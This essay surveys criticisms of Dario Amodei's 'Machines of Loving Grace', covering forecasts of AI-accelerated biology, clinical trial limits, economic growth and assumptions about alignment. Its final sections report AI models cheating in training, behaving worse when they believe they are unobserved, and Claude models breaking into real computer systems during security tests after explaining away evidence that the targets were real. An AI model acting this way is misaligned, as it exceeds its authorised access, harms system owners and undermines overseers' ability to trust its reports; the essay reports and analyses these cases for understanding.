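# Criticisms of the optimism in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

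## What the essay predicts and what it sets aside

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The essay, which takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem, describes how good the world could become if people build very capable AI and nothing goes badly wrong. Its best-known prediction is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10 years. Critics disagree about the essay's optimism, with some finding it far too bold and others too tame.

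Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist looking for better treatments, and that he joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. By 2024, though, he and his company were known for talking about AI's dangers, and some people took him for a "doomer". He wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to correct that impression.

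Amodei gave four reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before. First, he thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while what people do now can change the risks a great deal. Second, AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, a charge critics have since made against him. Third, he disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes most readers treat the whole subject as science fiction. He wrote the essay despite these concerns because he felt that fear alone would not motivate people and that they also needed something to hope for.

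### Powerful AI

Amodei avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of hype. He writes of "powerful AI", and by that he means a system, probably similar in form to today's chatbots, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, smart enough to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does so better than the most capable humans.
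- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or team up on one.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside. His predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

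Checking the predictions against events means counting from that starting point. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January sequel about risks, repeated the definition and said that such AI might be one or two years off. In June 2026 Amodei still wrote that it was likely to arrive if the steady improvement of AI models continued for "a year or two longer". By his own account, then, the period the predictions cover had not begun by the middle of 2026.

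### How much being smarter helps

Amodei rejects two views of what such a system would do. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He objects that building hardware and running experiments take time, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress, so smarter-than-human AI would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He rejects this view because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyze it.

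To find a middle position, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of labor, land or capital adds while everything else stays fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask how much faster or better a task goes with more intelligence, and what else limits it. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence and lists five factors that could keep those returns low.

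The first factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors compound so quickly that an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has kept each from mattering as much as it could have. The last is physical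 law, which even a superintelligence cannot break.

Amodei expects the other four bottlenecks to dominate at first and to ease with time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, improve the clinical trial system, or build instruments that collect the missing data. So a critic who says that Amodei treats intelligence as the only bottleneck has misread him. He says the key question is how fast the others ease and in what order.

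### Five areas, with falling confidence

Amodei is most confident about biology, where he guesses that powerful AI could speed up major discoveries at least tenfold. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". Medicine would then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cure most genetic disease, prevent Alzheimer's, and cut both cancer deaths and new cases by at least 95%.

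Amodei bases his 95% figure for cancer on death rates, which have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. He extends that trend through a century of human research and then compresses the century into a few years. A 2% yearly fall compounds to about 87% over 100 years, so reaching 95% depends on AI beating the trend somewhat. He points to drugs that treat cancer at its earliest stages and to treatments tailored to each tumor's genome. He reasons about aging in the same way. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so another doubling would bring it to 150, though he grants that nobody may be able to confirm this within the 5 to 10 years. He also concedes that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

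Amodei applies the same timetable to the mind. He once built probes for studying small groups of neurons, but he admits that he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He guesses that most mental illness is curable, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, which may include psychopathy, would be harder to cure. He also expects help for everyday problems, such as a quick temper or poor concentration. He leaves out mind uploading, which he considers possible in principle but probably more than 5 to 10 years away.

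Amodei is less certain about poverty, because economies involve many human constraints and a lot of complexity. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for incomes is 20% annual growth in the developing world. Half of that would come from economic decisions made with AI's help (several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century) and half from the natural spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, it would take close to the full 10 years, since income would multiply by about 2.5 in five years and by about 6 in ten. He says outright that this scenario won't happen by default.

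Amodei is less optimistic about peace and governance. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favor democracy or peace, and some reason to fear the opposite, because AI would improve propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI, which he calls an "entente strategy", but he still thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". He also has ideas for fairer courts and for public services that give people everything the law entitles them to, though he concedes that these ideas "may be unrealistically utopian".

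Amodei discusses work and meaning last, in a section he keeps short for lack of clear answers. He doubts that people will find life pointless merely because an AI could do everything better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything now and don't much mind. He worries more about income. He expects people to keep their jobs for a while by doing the parts that AI does badly. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of whatever replaces it.

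### What has to go right

These predictions describe a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". The biggest condition is alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Amodei mentions it only briefly, when discussing human constraints. He says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that if the AI were unaligned, the discussion would return to risks.

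He also assumes that the effects stay bounded. In a footnote, he says powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but he expects the limiting factors to reduce the effect. His predictions also depend on politics, and he repeatedly reminds readers that success requires efforts that governments, companies and charities may not make. In the 2026 sequel, Amodei described the earlier essay as "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood", one that had already dealt with its risks.

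### A forecast or a hope

Readers soon disagreed about whether Amodei was describing a good outcome or claiming that it would happen, and much of the argument concerned one footnote. In the main text, he calls his claims "predictions" and warns that most people will find them radical. In the footnote, he writes that some readers will instead find the picture "pretty tame" and should "touch grass", internet slang for getting out more. He adds that tame is good for society, because people can handle only so much change at once and the pace he describes is probably close to the limit.

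*AI #86*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, collects the dispute that followed. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, objected that whether a tame picture is good for society has no bearing on whether it is accurate. He did not accuse Amodei of dishonesty, but he thought some of the statements, such as those on economic growth, were tame in the sense of "likely inaccurate". He added that if Amodei was only portraying the future he wanted, calling it a prediction was misleading. A commenter posting as Kurt Ographien replied that the essay is "explicitly normative, not predictive", because it describes a good future and Amodei thinks a good future would be tame. Mowshowitz found either project reasonable if the author makes clear which one it is, and he thought Amodei had not. He read the essay as a prediction of how fast things could go. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, read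 it as a lower bound on what AI could achieve once the biggest dangers were out of the way.

The essay seems to make predictions in some areas and set goals in others. The compressed 21st century is a conditional forecast, since Amodei calls it "my basic prediction" and argues for the number. He labels the 20% growth rate a goal, and the pages on democracy are closer to a call to action. Barnett's complaint does apply to the footnote, which conflates how fast things could go with how fast they should. The two may be compatible if people dislike upheaval and choose to slow the pace, because tameness would then be a prediction about their choices. But Amodei never makes that argument, and his belief that powerful market forces drive AI weighs against it.

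Since then, Amodei has talked more and more like a forecaster. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", in the same essay that asked companies to slow down. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quoted a video clip in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be relics of the past in "less than a decade". In another clip, transcribed by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, he says five, ten or fifteen years. These statements count from today, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* counted from the arrival of powerful AI. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) still complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

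### Who objects to which premise

Critics disagree about whether the essay overestimates or underestimates the speed of progress. Cowen thinks that human imperfection and legal constraints will limit progress more than Amodei expects, and the essayist T. Greer doubts that new technology would produce economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Within days of the essay's publication, Benjamin Riley mocked the idea of powerful AI in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (2024). Barnett, by contrast, expects faster change than Amodei describes.

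The physicist Max Tegmark, the commentator Liron Shapira, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, object that Amodei assumes a solution to alignment, which they say nobody knows how to solve. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, replied to Shapira that the people building AI need a picture of the future they are working toward.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, is troubled by the plan for democracies and asks how rival states would react if they learned that someone meant to overtake them permanently. Greer doubts that liberal democracy would win everywhere even if everyone heard the truth. Torres distrusts the motive behind the essay and argues that the talk of curing disease is marketing for a project to replace human beings with something "posthuman".

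## Whether more intelligence would speed up science tenfold

Amodei bases his "compressed 21st century" on an argument about how biology advances. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or alter them precisely, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, is one of his main examples. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers limits how often such discoveries come, and that researchers could work on most of them at the same time. He concludes that a huge workforce of AI biologists could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, and that new medicines would follow quickly because clinical trials go fast when a drug works very well.

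Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because experiments take time and need repeating however clever the experimenter is. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

### Is biology short of talent?

Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that more intelligence would speed up science tenfold. A tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. And the successful projects were often small ones that nobody expected much from, so he doubts that money was the limit.

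This history has other possible explanations. People who make several discoveries may also have the best laboratories. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not show that they belong to an immune system until 2007, so much of the 25 years went into finding out what CRISPR was. A cleverer biologist might have guessed sooner but would still have had to test the guess. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work lacked other scientists' support for years. More intelligence would have helped there only if it had persuaded funders.

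Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology essay publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". He points out that researchers spend up to a week copying a piece of DNA and getting it into cells, a step that nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires. Human cells divide only about once a day. If a biologist moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, the only way to find out whether it will make a working protein is to try it. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse and whose laboratory needed six months to work out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

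Amodei answers that he imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, rather than a data-analysis program. Such an AI could collect the data that biologists lack, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow. McCarty suggests switching from *E. coli*, which doubles about every 20 minutes, to a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. That would roughly halve the time spent waiting for bacteria to grow. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from running many more experiments at once and choosing them better. That seems plausible for inventing laboratory tools, but finding out whether a treatment works in people is harder to speed up.

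### A worked example

According to *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, nine new drug companies took a median of 5.1 years to get from their first financing to their first human trial, and a median of 7.9 years from there to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table below treats the total of 13 years as one round, meaning one chance to try an idea in patients and learn from the result. The numbers are only illustrative, since the sample is small and includes only drugs that succeeded.

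| Scenario | Before trials (years) | Trials and approval (years) | One round (years) | Rounds in 5 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 5.1 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Earlier work ten times faster | 0.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Earlier work ten times faster, one-year trials | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 to 6.6 |

If AI speeds up only the work before trials, the whole process goes about one and a half times as fast, allowing about one round in 5 to 10 years. If trials and approval together also took only about a year, that period would allow three to six. At today's pace, 50 to 100 years would allow about four to eight rounds, so on these numbers Amodei's forecast nearly works with the faster trials and approval, but falls far short without them. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that getting from first trial to approval took about 10.5 years for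 2011 to 2020. At that speed, even instant research wouldn't get one new drug approved within a decade.

The example also leaves out the years scientists usually spend developing a technology before companies form around it. According to *Timelines of translational science*, the median time from the start of a technology is 29 years to its first clinical trial and 36 years to its first approved drug.

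Parallel work makes up for some of this. Companies could test thousands of drugs in a single round, and if AI chose them well enough, one round might find cures for many diseases. But Amodei himself expects that researchers will need "a few tries", and each new try can start only after the results of the last are in.

### Could trials take one year?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to show that it does more good than harm. If a drug has a large effect, researchers can show that it works with a smaller study, and regulators approve it more readily. They approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

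Promising drugs tend to get through development faster, but usually by much less than tenfold. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a clinical development time of eight months for the fastest Covid vaccines in Europe, compared with a median of 7.3 years for all the infectious-disease medicines in its sample. Among drugs for rare diseases, those with "fast track" or "breakthrough" status in the US took a median of 7.2 years to develop and the rest took 8.2, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. The gap is wider in cancer, where *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports about 4.9 years of clinical development for personalized drugs and 7.8 for others. Few of these drugs come close to being a cure, so these figures don't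 rule out much faster trials for better drugs. But Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease that researchers could count enough infections within months.

Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a better drug doesn't by itself make a trial faster. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, was responding to an interview in which Amodei again suggested one-year trials. She thinks he confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well improve on that, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see the drug's effects.

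Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict human responses so well that 83.7% of final trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. The final trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them.

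Teslo goes a little too far when she treats the length of a trial as largely independent of the drug. If a drug prevented nearly every fracture, its benefit would be clear after far fewer fractures, so Amodei is right that large effects make trials shorter. The osteoporosis drugs were likely to pass their trials, but that doesn't mean they worked extremely well. Her objection is stronger for conditions that take decades to develop, and strongest for aging, because observing a treatment add 50 years to a life takes at least 50 years.

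One way around this is to measure an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density for fractures. An AI might find many such signs. But Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than any gap in the science. A reader replied in the comments at Asimov Press that Teslo was picturing today's AI, and that a system smarter than the best researchers might grow organs to test drugs on, or build simulations good enough to predict results in people. Teslo argues in the essay itself that such simulations would need a lot of human data, which come from trials.

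Amodei has since moved some way toward the critics. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval process "will get jammed up", and he called for reform. There are already signs of a queue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz notes in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over a decade while US approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Fortune (2025) reported that 75 drugs or vaccines from companies using AI had entered trials, which indicates how much AI adds to the queue but not whether the drugs work any better.

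### Rules that intelligence can't change alone

Teslo's examples support Cowen's view that laws and institutions will hold progress back. Some fixes don't need AI. American regulators could now copy Australia, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the US.

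Mowshowitz rejects the objection that the physical world is slow, which he attributes to T. Greer among others. He calls it "intelligence denialism" and says that people who make it imagine AI as a list of new gadgets whose effects they can add up. In his view, a sufficiently intelligent system would look for a way around each obstacle, for instance by designing experiments that avoid the usual ethical and regulatory restrictions. He thinks biology could go even faster than Amodei predicts if people allow it, but Cowen doubts that they will. For example, even if an AI drafted an excellent law on clinical trials, a legislature would still have to pass it.

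Amodei told Patel that he worries less about this in rich countries, because regulators there find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He worries more about poor countries, where markets often don't work well. He noted that health workers have had a polio vaccine for decades and are still trying to wipe out the disease in remote places.

### Research and economic growth

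Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), object to the focus on research for a different reason. They expect AI to make the economy grow perhaps ten times faster than today, or more, but mainly by doing ordinary work. They estimate that research and development accounts for roughly 20% of US labor productivity growth since 1988 (about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year), while investment in things like equipment and buildings accounts for about half.

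They also reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone. The rest include preparing tissue samples, using laboratory instruments and directing studies. They conclude that by the time AI can replace a researcher, it will already have taken over a large share of other jobs.

The task count is a good argument against an AI that only reasons, but Amodei's virtual biologist can also direct robots and people. His 5 to 10 years begin only once it exists. If Erdil and Barnett are right, it will arrive later than he thinks, and only after much more disruption at work than his essay suggests. Their productivity figures also leave out much of what he cares about. A cure for Alzheimer's would be an enormous gain but would do little for output per worker, since most patients have retired.

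Greer's doubt about quick economic gains applies most clearly to the poorest countries. In Amodei's "dream scenario", total output grows by 20% a year. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so income per person there would rise from $2,000 to roughly $9,700 in ten years, compared with about $12,400 if the population stayed constant.

### Answering questions and asking them

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, questions whether AI will have the right kind of intelligence. He agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but if current trends continue, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf was an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he could answer other people's questions but had trouble doubting what he had learned.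 Copernicus needed such doubt to make his breakthrough, which contradicted what every expert of his day believed. Wolf thinks developers are building AI models with the same weakness he had when they judge them by hard exam questions with known answers.

Wolf tried to say in advance what would change his mind. An AI might do so by inventing a board game as good as Go, but not by playing a brilliant move in Go, because the rules already define the problem. In mathematics, he wanted to see an AI connect unrelated fields and open up a new area of research. He predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this wouldn't count.

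Amodei shares a little of this doubt. He told Patel he was very confident about tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and that his remaining uncertainty concerned tasks such as writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. He is almost sure AI will manage those too, because he already sees skills carry over from checkable tasks to others. Still, his forecast for biology depends on discoveries like CRISPR.

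By Wolf's standard, an AI that solved a famous old problem would only be answering a question people had already asked. That standard may be stricter than medicine needs. People have long asked how to prevent Alzheimer's, and an AI that could answer only questions like that would still do a great deal of good.

### Had powerful AI arrived in 2026?

Early in the year, Amodei himself said that powerful AI did not yet exist. He told Patel that if a "country of geniuses" existed, everyone in Washington would know it. AI was already writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic, but powerful AI must be able to do any work a person does at a computer, and he said models still needed to use computers more reliably. He recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter.

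In June Amodei still expected powerful AI to take another year or two, so what AI had done for medicine by then can't show whether the tenfold forecast is right. The essay set no firm date for powerful AI, but Amodei has sounded surer of the timing since. In the Patel interview he recalled predicting it for "2026, maybe 2027", and he put the chance that it would arrive within ten years at 90% or more. He gave roughly even odds that it would take only one to three years.

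## Whether AI would be aligned and the world stay stable

Even if powerful AI speeds up science as much as Amodei hopes, his forecast depends on the AI doing what people want and the world staying fairly normal for 5 to 10 years. Many critics of these assumptions agree with him about how powerful AI could become, and some expect it to become far more powerful than he describes.

### Assuming a can opener

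Mowshowitz called *Machines of Loving Grace* a "mostly good essay" but complained that Amodei "assumes a can opener", a reference to an old joke about how an economist stranded with only canned food solves the problem. He meant that Amodei assumes people can control AI. Mowshowitz didn't mind a thought experiment about the upside, but he worried that readers would take it for a forecast. He doesn't think people will solve alignment by default.

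Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei never says how the control works and seems to imagine different kinds of control in different places. That is a fair reading. In the pages on biology, AI acts like the head of a laboratory and tells people which experiments to run. In the pages on peace, it is a tool that democracies have and their rivals lack. In the pages on work, Amodei floats an economy in which AI systems give resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding. An AI that only follows orders would suit a government, but it couldn't run that economy on its own judgment, and an AI with the values to do so might refuse the government's orders. Mowshowitz thinks this confusion reflects a real difficulty, since people can't agree on what solving alignment would look like.

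Habryka compared the essay to listing all the wonderful things people could do with nuclear explosions if they could shape them, such as light shows and very precise cutting. In his analogy, the hard part is shaping the blast, which nobody knows how to do. He expects progress to take longer than Amodei does, but his main objection was that Amodei seemed to be implicitly forecasting "enormous progress on controlling and aligning AI systems", and he couldn't see where it would come from. Shapira, more harshly, accused Amodei of sweeping an "intractable" problem "into almost a footnote" and called it a "rotten assumption" that alignment could keep pace with AI's abilities.

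Critch had defended the essay as a goal for people building AI, though he granted that it isn't the best reading for people writing AI laws. He was 97% sure that the control problem is tractable but still gave a 25% chance that nobody solves it, in which case Amodei's condition would not be met. Mowshowitz found a 75% chance of success reasonable if the problem is tractable, but he called the 97% "absurd" and noted that Anthropic claims much less certainty.

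### Can the condition be set aside?

One defense of Amodei is that he describes what would happen if people had aligned AI, so doubting that they will have it doesn't make his description wrong. A surgeon can likewise tell a patient about life after a successful operation without promising that the operation will succeed.

The way people control AI also affects which benefits they can get from it. If people keep AI safe by approving every important step it takes, a country of geniuses would spend much of its time waiting, and Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology would shrink. Alignment methods might also work only up to a certain level of ability. Developers would then have to stop there, and some diseases might stay uncured. So Amodei needs alignment that reduces speed and ability only slightly, which is a stronger condition than the one he states. This is why Habryka called it "kind of confused"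 to set the issue aside.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), a Windows on Theory blog essay with a title inspired by Amodei's, is much more precise about what alignment requires. It would count technical alignment as solved if AIs of any intelligence followed the intent of their instructions as well as the words, and if people could get an accurate account of what the AIs did and why. Such an AI wouldn't need to love humanity, and it might carry out a harmful order. Amodei's aligned AI "would not want to" break laws or harm people, so the two essays assume different kinds of aligned AI.

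The author is optimistic about reaching this goal, at least approximately, and compares it to cryptography. Lengthening an encryption key reduces an attacker's chance of success exponentially, so a little extra computing adds a lot of security. Nobody knows yet whether reliable alignment will take as little extra effort. The author worries more about partial success than total failure, because companies might deploy AI that seems safe and discover too late that it fails in unusual situations.

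Fully succeeding at alignment could also make the world less stable. One critic gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed his instructions by treating a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. A perfectly obedient AI in his place would have passed the warning on.

### Would AI stop near the level of top humans?

Amodei's main reason for expecting a fairly orderly decade is the argument in his tenth footnote that the limiting factors will reduce the effect of AI that builds smarter AI. In a hypothetical research project that is nine-tenths thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments, an AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would finish the project about five times as fast. Thinking 100 times as fast would speed the project up about nine times, and even unlimited intelligence couldn't speed it up more than ten times. If medical research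 works this way, it hardly matters for medicine whether AI stays at the level of a genius or goes far beyond it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that the waiting time might not stay fixed. He expected AI to put many times more thought into each bottleneck than civilization has put into any topic, and he didn't see how anyone could be confident that most of them couldn't be avoided. In the example above, halving the waiting time would double the maximum speed. Greenblatt also saw no argument that AI would stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years. If Amodei expected people to slow down on purpose, Greenblatt wanted him to say so.

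Greenblatt expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beats top experts in 2027 and whoever is in control goes as fast as possible. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries only about ten thousand times as much energy as people use, so this would take an enormous industry in space within eight years. Readers can accept his objection without believing this forecast.

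Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it strange to imagine a million Nobel laureates thinking at 100 times human speed and then ask what happens if nothing out of science fiction follows. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if powerful AI existed for five or more years while the economy stayed normal and AI's abilities didn't rise much further.

If the essay describes the least that aligned AI could do for people, as Cotra reads it, then stopping at genius level only makes Amodei's forecast cautious. But a cautious estimate of the benefits may also understate the dangers. Footnote 10 is about how quickly science would advance, and an AI far smarter than people could be much harder to control even if it cured diseases no faster.

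An Anthropic employee, who claimed no special knowledge of Amodei's views, suggested on LessWrong several ways that progress might stay slow after powerful AI arrives:

- The methods that align a genius-level AI might fail on a much smarter one, and aligned AIs would refuse to build a successor they couldn't trust.
- Improving AI while keeping it aligned might simply take much longer than improving it carelessly.
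- The AIs might advise people to settle some difficult philosophical questions before going further.
- One group might get far enough ahead to hold its rivals back, and then see no need to hurry.
- AI might help countries agree to slow down.
- Experiments might stay slow, and ordinary rules, such as zoning laws for datacenters, might add further delays.

The employee still gave 50 to 60% odds that mind uploading and a vast expansion into space would come within ten years of the first powerful AI, up from 30 to 40% at the start of the discussion. The employee also conceded that critics could fairly fault the essay for hiding an assumption of deliberate slowdown.

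Several of these reasons work only if the AI is already aligned. A misaligned system has no obvious reason to recommend caution or refuse to build its successor. Alignment also depends on stability. If AI keeps improving quickly, researchers have to align a smarter system every few months with methods they developed for the last one. Amodei treats alignment and a manageable pace as separate matters, but losing either would probably mean losing the other.

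Mowshowitz also doubts that daily life would stay normal for long, even with AI under control. He calls Amodei's reasons for expecting people to keep their jobs "pure cope" in the long run and guesses that those reasons will stop applying fairly quickly. People would then have to live on resources they control, work that customers want a human to do, or what society gives them. He agrees with Amodei that people can enjoy things AI does better, as chess shows. But he suspects such pursuits will "ring hollow" unless people find some larger purpose behind them.

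### Amodei's later answer

Amodei supplied much of the missing discussion in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the idea that AI will simply do what its developers train it to, since companies have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the tasks.

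Amodei also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably try to seize power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to pursue many goals will learn to seek power too. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument for a proof. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training data and don't single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability" but says no one can show from first principles that it is even probable.

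Amodei proposes to reduce the risk in four ways. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains the values it should have. Its researchers look inside the model for signs of deception, and the company monitors how its models behave and publishes the problems it finds. He also wants laws, starting with ones that require AI companies to disclose more. His goal for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". He didn't want to rely on testing alone, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered one model to make it believe it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse.

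Mowshowitz liked parts of the sequel, but in his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accused Amodei of attacking a strawman, because the worry about power doesn't depend on a single narrow goal. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who points out that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky is right, so Amodei can't answer the argument by saying that models have many motives. Amodei's observation about personalities is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how models pursue their goals as well as how many they have. Mowshowitz expects these quirks to fade as AI becomes more capable, which we can't test with experiments on today's models.

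Mowshowitz thinks the constitution is the best approach available now, but he doubts it would be enough on its own for much more advanced AI. He also agrees with Greenblatt that Amodei still writes as if progress would mostly stop once AI reached the level of a country of geniuses. Mowshowitz thinks such a country would immediately start building better AI, so it makes little sense to ask what the world would look like after years with AI at that level.

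Another critic he quotes, Harlan Stewart, noticed a change in the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic said it was best to act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless there was enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support much more significant action. These positions are compatible if the first was about how careful developers should be and the second was about what governments should force on everyone. Still, anyone who takes the 2023 position seriously would want governments to prepare before the evidence arrives.

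### What happened in 2026

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had often written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated.

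After a closer look, the company concluded that the models had been misaligned. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

These cases don't look like attempts to seize power. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The models were also running without the safeguards that released products have. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

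The incidents don't contradict Amodei's claim about what an aligned AI would do, because an AI that breaks into a stranger's computers isn't aligned by his definition. But they show that a company that had worked on alignment since its founding, and knew its models could do milder versions of this, hadn't yet built an aligned AI. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* defines alignment as requiring accurate reports as well as obedience, and Claude Mythos 5 fell short of that definition too. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

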